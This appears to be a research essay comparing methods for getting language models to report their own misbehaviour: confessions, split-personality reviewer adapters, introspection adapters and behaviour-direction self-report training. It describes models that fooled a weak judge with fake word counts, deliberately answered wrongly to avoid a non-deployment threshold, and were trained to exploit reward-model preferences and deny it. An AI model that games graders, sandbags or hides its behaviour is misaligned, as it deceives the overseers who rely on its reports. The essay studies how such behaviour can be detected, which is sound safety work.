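OpenAI tested the argument with a judge that was bad at counting words. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to add "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, which fooled the judge more and more often. The same weak judge scored the confessions, but checking a specific admitted failure is easier than finding one, and the model eventually confessed nearly 100% of the time when it had failed the task.

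The experiment supports the argument about rewards but provides little evidence about grounding. In OpenAI's published example, the confession states that the first sentence "does not appear to have 12 words". Anyone could check this by counting, and the wording reads like an inspection of the text. The model's chain of thought offered a further clue, since it noted that the counts might be only approximate.

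### What confessions miss

Every case has one of four outcomes, depending on whether the model followed its instructions and whether it confessed to breaking them. OpenAI reports an average false-negative rate of 4.4% across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, where a false negative means that the model broke an instruction and did not confess. If this is a share of all cases, the share of violations that went unconfessed could be much higher. For example, if the model misbehaved in 20% of cases, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations.

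False confessions seem fairly uncommon. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. When the model had not misbehaved, it mostly denied the misbehaviour or did not mention it in its confessions, and training made little difference.

Training mattered more when the model had misbehaved. Its confessions more often identified a specific instruction it had broken, instead of expressing uncertainty about whether it had broken any. That is an improvement, but it may come from checking more thoroughly, since a model that reports being unsure whether it cheated is not necessarily hiding anything.

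OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not detected its mistake. This is what we would expect if confessions draw on what the network represented during the task, since it cannot report a violation it does not represent. But the same pattern would appear if the model only read its transcript as an outsider would, because blatant tricks are easier to spot than subtle errors.

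In one test, the model is told that it will not be deployed if it scores above 50%, which gives it a reason to answer wrongly on purpose. Confessions on this test got worse after training. Barak and colleagues found that most of the failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not explain that it was trying to stay below the threshold. The wrong answers are visible in the conversation, but the reason for them is harder to infer.

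Confessions also did poorly at revealing the influence of a hint or bias. Barak and colleagues found that, in many cases, a monitoring model was worse at detecting such influences when given the confession than when given the chain of thought. This is unsurprising, because confessions are meant to report broken instructions, and a model influenced by a hint may not have broken any.

Barak and colleagues see the shared weights as a possible advantage. While confessing, the model can use attention to read the internal states it had while answering, including information it never wrote down. They propose testing whether confessions are more accurate about the model's own answers than about another model's answers. Ideally, the other model would be a near-twin, and the chain of thought would be removed from both sets of conversations. OpenAI found that confessions still work when the model answers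 without a chain of thought, so this test should be practical.

### A reviewer that cannot change the actor

*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) puts the reporter in an adapter that stays off while the model answers. The adapter then switches on, and a short text prompts the model to review what it just did. The model writes a review that ends in PASS or FAIL, and the system deletes the review before the conversation continues. Training the reviewer therefore cannot change how the model acts, an effect similar to a stop-gradient on the report side.

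The labels come from another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It writes a task with two system prompts, one neutral and one that encourages a fault, such as flattering the author of a weak essay. The model being trained responds to both. Claude is given both responses, along with the prompt that produced each, and writes the reviews that the adapter learns to produce. An ordinary reader who saw only one response would lack that comparison, so predicting that reader's opinion should not be enough to match the labels.

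The main test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had trained to exploit fictional preferences of reward models and to deny doing so. One such preference was for mentioning the populations of countries, even where they are irrelevant. Half of the responses under review contained an exploit of this kind.

| Reviewer | Exploits caught | Clean responses passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
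| Test model without the adapter | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary Llama without the adapter | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Adapter on for the whole conversation, trained on ordinary Llama's responses | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Adapter on for the whole conversation, trained on the test model's responses | 96.3% | 95.6% | 96.0% |
| Adapter on only for the review, trained on ordinary Llama's responses | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |
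| Adapter on only for the review, trained on the test model's responses | 96.6% | 78.0% | 87.3% |

The adapters trained on the test model's responses had no examples of reward hacking or closely related faults in their training data, so their skill at reviewing carried over to a new kind of misbehaviour.

The 24-point lead over ordinary Llama may not reflect privileged access, because ordinary Llama had no training as a reviewer and no information about the fictional preferences. A fair comparison would use an outside model that had both the training and the information and lacked only the internal states behind the response.

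The reviewer used knowledge that was not in the conversation and must have come from the model's weights. Its reviews often named a fictional Oxford study that described the preferences. When Dietz and colleagues switched the reviewer on in an empty conversation, it could list some of the model's trained habits, such as asking for tips when writing in German.

But this knowledge may be about the preferences in general, not about how the model produced a particular response. According to *Introspection Adapters*, the test model was trained on synthetic documents as well as examples of the behaviour. The reviewer could notice an irrelevant population figure, match it to a preference it had read about, and infer the motive, as the bank's model recites the staff handbook. Dietz's research report, also titled *Split Personality Training*, adds that the clean responses came from ordinary Llama.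 The reviewer passed 95% of them, although the test model had not written them and so had no earlier reasoning of its own to recall.

A useful control would insert the same exploits into responses from another model. If the reviewer still wrote "I included this because my reward model favours it", it would be inferring a motive from the text. Dietz and colleagues propose training the reviewer to recognise responses it did not write, which might push it to use the internal states.

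Dietz and colleagues also tried to estimate how much the reviewer relies on its own reasoning. They swapped the neutral and biased system prompts while keeping the responses, so that each response followed the wrong prompt. For a Gemma reviewer trained and tested on Gemma's responses, accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points. For one trained and tested on Qwen's responses, where Gemma had no reasoning of its own to recall, it fell by 4.5. They attribute the 4.7-point difference to knowledge of the model's own reasoning. This estimate, which they call approximate, assumes that the swap would otherwise have lowered both reviewers' accuracy equally.

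### Reading the actor's untouched state

The last two rows of the table give the most direct evidence of what sharing an internal state contributes. When the adapter is on for the whole conversation, the model reprocesses the earlier text with altered weights, so the reviewer reads new internal states instead of the ones that produced the answer. When the adapter is on only for the review, the reviewer reads the original states unchanged.

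The second version was less accurate, averaging 84.8% and 87.3%, compared with 96.0%. It should have been more accurate if those original states were the best source for an honest report.

The explanation Dietz and colleagues offer concerns attention, the mechanism by which a model retrieves information from earlier tokens. Each later token $i$ produces a query and each earlier token $j$ produces a key. The better they match, the more information the model retrieves from $j$. With the adapter on throughout, the match is

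$$s_{ij} = \big((W_Q + \Delta_Q)\, h_i\big) \cdot \big((W_K + \Delta_K)\, h_j\big)$$

where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the internal states at the two tokens, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the model's original weights, and $\Delta_Q$ and $\Delta_K$ are the adapter's changes. When the adapter is on only for the review, $\Delta_K$ is zero for every token in the answer. The reviewer can learn to search differently, but it cannot change the keys to make relevant information easier to find.

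That could matter because the actor's states are suited to its own use. A state may contain a sign that the model is cheating, but if the actor never uses that sign again, the state's key may not make it easy to retrieve. Dietz also suggests a simpler explanation. An adapter that is on throughout can process the answer at every earlier token, and the extra computation alone might account for the difference.

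One test of the first explanation, proposed in a discussion under Dietz's report, is to train an adapter that changes only the keys. If the adapter recovers most of the lost accuracy, the information was probably in the original states but hard to find.

Some of the gap may also come from a poorly set threshold. The reviewer in the last row caught as many exploits as the best one, and was less accurate only because it failed too many clean responses. Dietz notes that the written reviews were sometimes right when the verdict was wrong, particularly in this version. Pasquali and colleagues' betting networks had a similar problem. Dietz and colleagues trained each configuration only once and reported the best of two to four wordings of the review prompt, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, the reporter did no better with exact access to the actor's state than it did by reprocessing the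 conversation.

### Reports with no conversation to read

Removing the conversation altogether prevents a model from inferring its behaviour from it. *Introspection Adapters* trains a single adapter across hundreds of models derived from the same original model. Researchers had given each one a known behaviour, such as bringing up tidal pools in any context or downplaying fire risks. The adapter learns to make each model describe its own behaviour when asked general questions, while the weights that produce the behaviour stay frozen.

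Developers can then attach the same adapter to a new model. The adapter cannot contain the answer, because it was trained before anyone applied it to that model, and the question does not reveal it. So unless it is a lucky guess, a correct description must draw on the new model's weights. The description could still draw on a stored fact that plays no part in the behaviour, so this design does not rule out causal bypassing. The paper does not claim to have shown introspection in the strict sense.

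On 56 models trained to hide a behaviour, an auditing agent with this adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. On the test model that Dietz and colleagues used, the adapter revealed 16 of 52 behaviours, but never the objective behind them, to score well with reward models. It also often described behaviours from its own training that the test model did not have.

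On Qwen3 14B, an adapter as small as rank 1 in a single layer achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. The paper's explanation is that the models already hold the information in a form close to words, and the adapter mainly prompts them to express it.

### Training towards the behaviour's own direction

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found this approach unreliable. The shared adapter could describe one model that inserted French phrases into English text, but never a similar model that switched to French entirely. They instead train a new reporting adapter for each model. Their method requires the data used to train the behaviour into the model, but no written description of it.

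They first look for the behaviour in the model's internal state. For each selected layer $\ell$, they record the state just before the model responds and compute

$$v_\ell = \text{mean}\big(h_\ell \text{ on training prompts}\big) - \text{mean}\big(h_\ell \text{ on neutral prompts}\big)$$

The direction $v_\ell$ should capture what distinguishes the learned behaviour from ordinary responses. They then ask general questions, such as whether anything is unusual about how the model responds, and train the adapter on the loss

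$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \frac{\lambda_A}{n} \sum_{\ell} \max\big(0,\; \eta - \cos(h_\ell, v_\ell)\big) + \lambda_S L_{\text{stable}}$$

The first term keeps the answers in ordinary English. Without it, 498 of 500 answers from the French-switching model were in French. The second term, averaged over $n$ layers, pushes the state during the answer towards the behaviour's direction until their cosine similarity reaches $\eta$, which is 0.2 in the main experiments. The third discourages the model from performing the behaviour instead of describing it.

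The researchers tested seven behaviours and one control model with no hidden behaviour. They counted a question as a success if at least one of five answers described the behaviour. The average success rate was 66%, compared with 39% for the shared adapter, and the share of answers that invented a behaviour fell from 59% to 29%.

To check that the direction mattered, Kutsyk and Zieliński rotated the directions for all layers together. This kept their lengths and the angles between them but removed their connection to the behaviour. With the real directions, 16.6% of the French-switching model's answers correctly described the behaviour in English, compared with none of 500 with the rotated ones. Pushing the internal state hard in an arbitrary direction is therefore not enough to produce a correct report.

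A second test is evidence against the idea that the adapter merely repeats its training data. Kutsyk and Zieliński trained a separate reporting adapter at each of five stages of the model's training, using the same data each time. When the model had barely learned to switch to French, the adapters succeeded on at most 8% of questions. Once the model had mostly learned to switch, they succeeded on more than half.

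The reports still left out an important part of the cause. The French-switching model responded in French only when the prompt contained a particular marker, but the reporting adapter did not reveal it. Across the experiments, correct descriptions often came with an invented condition, such as the user greeting the model in Spanish.

The researchers also trained the model's behaviour weights together with the reporting adapter, which is closer to Christiano's original plan. The rate of correct reports fell to 7% of its previous level. They explain that the reporting loss weakened the behaviour the model was supposed to describe.

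These experiments show that the behaviour's internal trace helps determine the report's content, but the training creates this link. The adapter learns to produce a state like the one behind the behaviour whenever someone asks a general question. It may also store the answer in its own weights, and then the report would no longer depend on the model's behaviour after training. One test would be to attach the finished adapter to the original Qwen3, which never learned to switch to French. If that model also reported switching to French, the report would be coming from the adapter alone.
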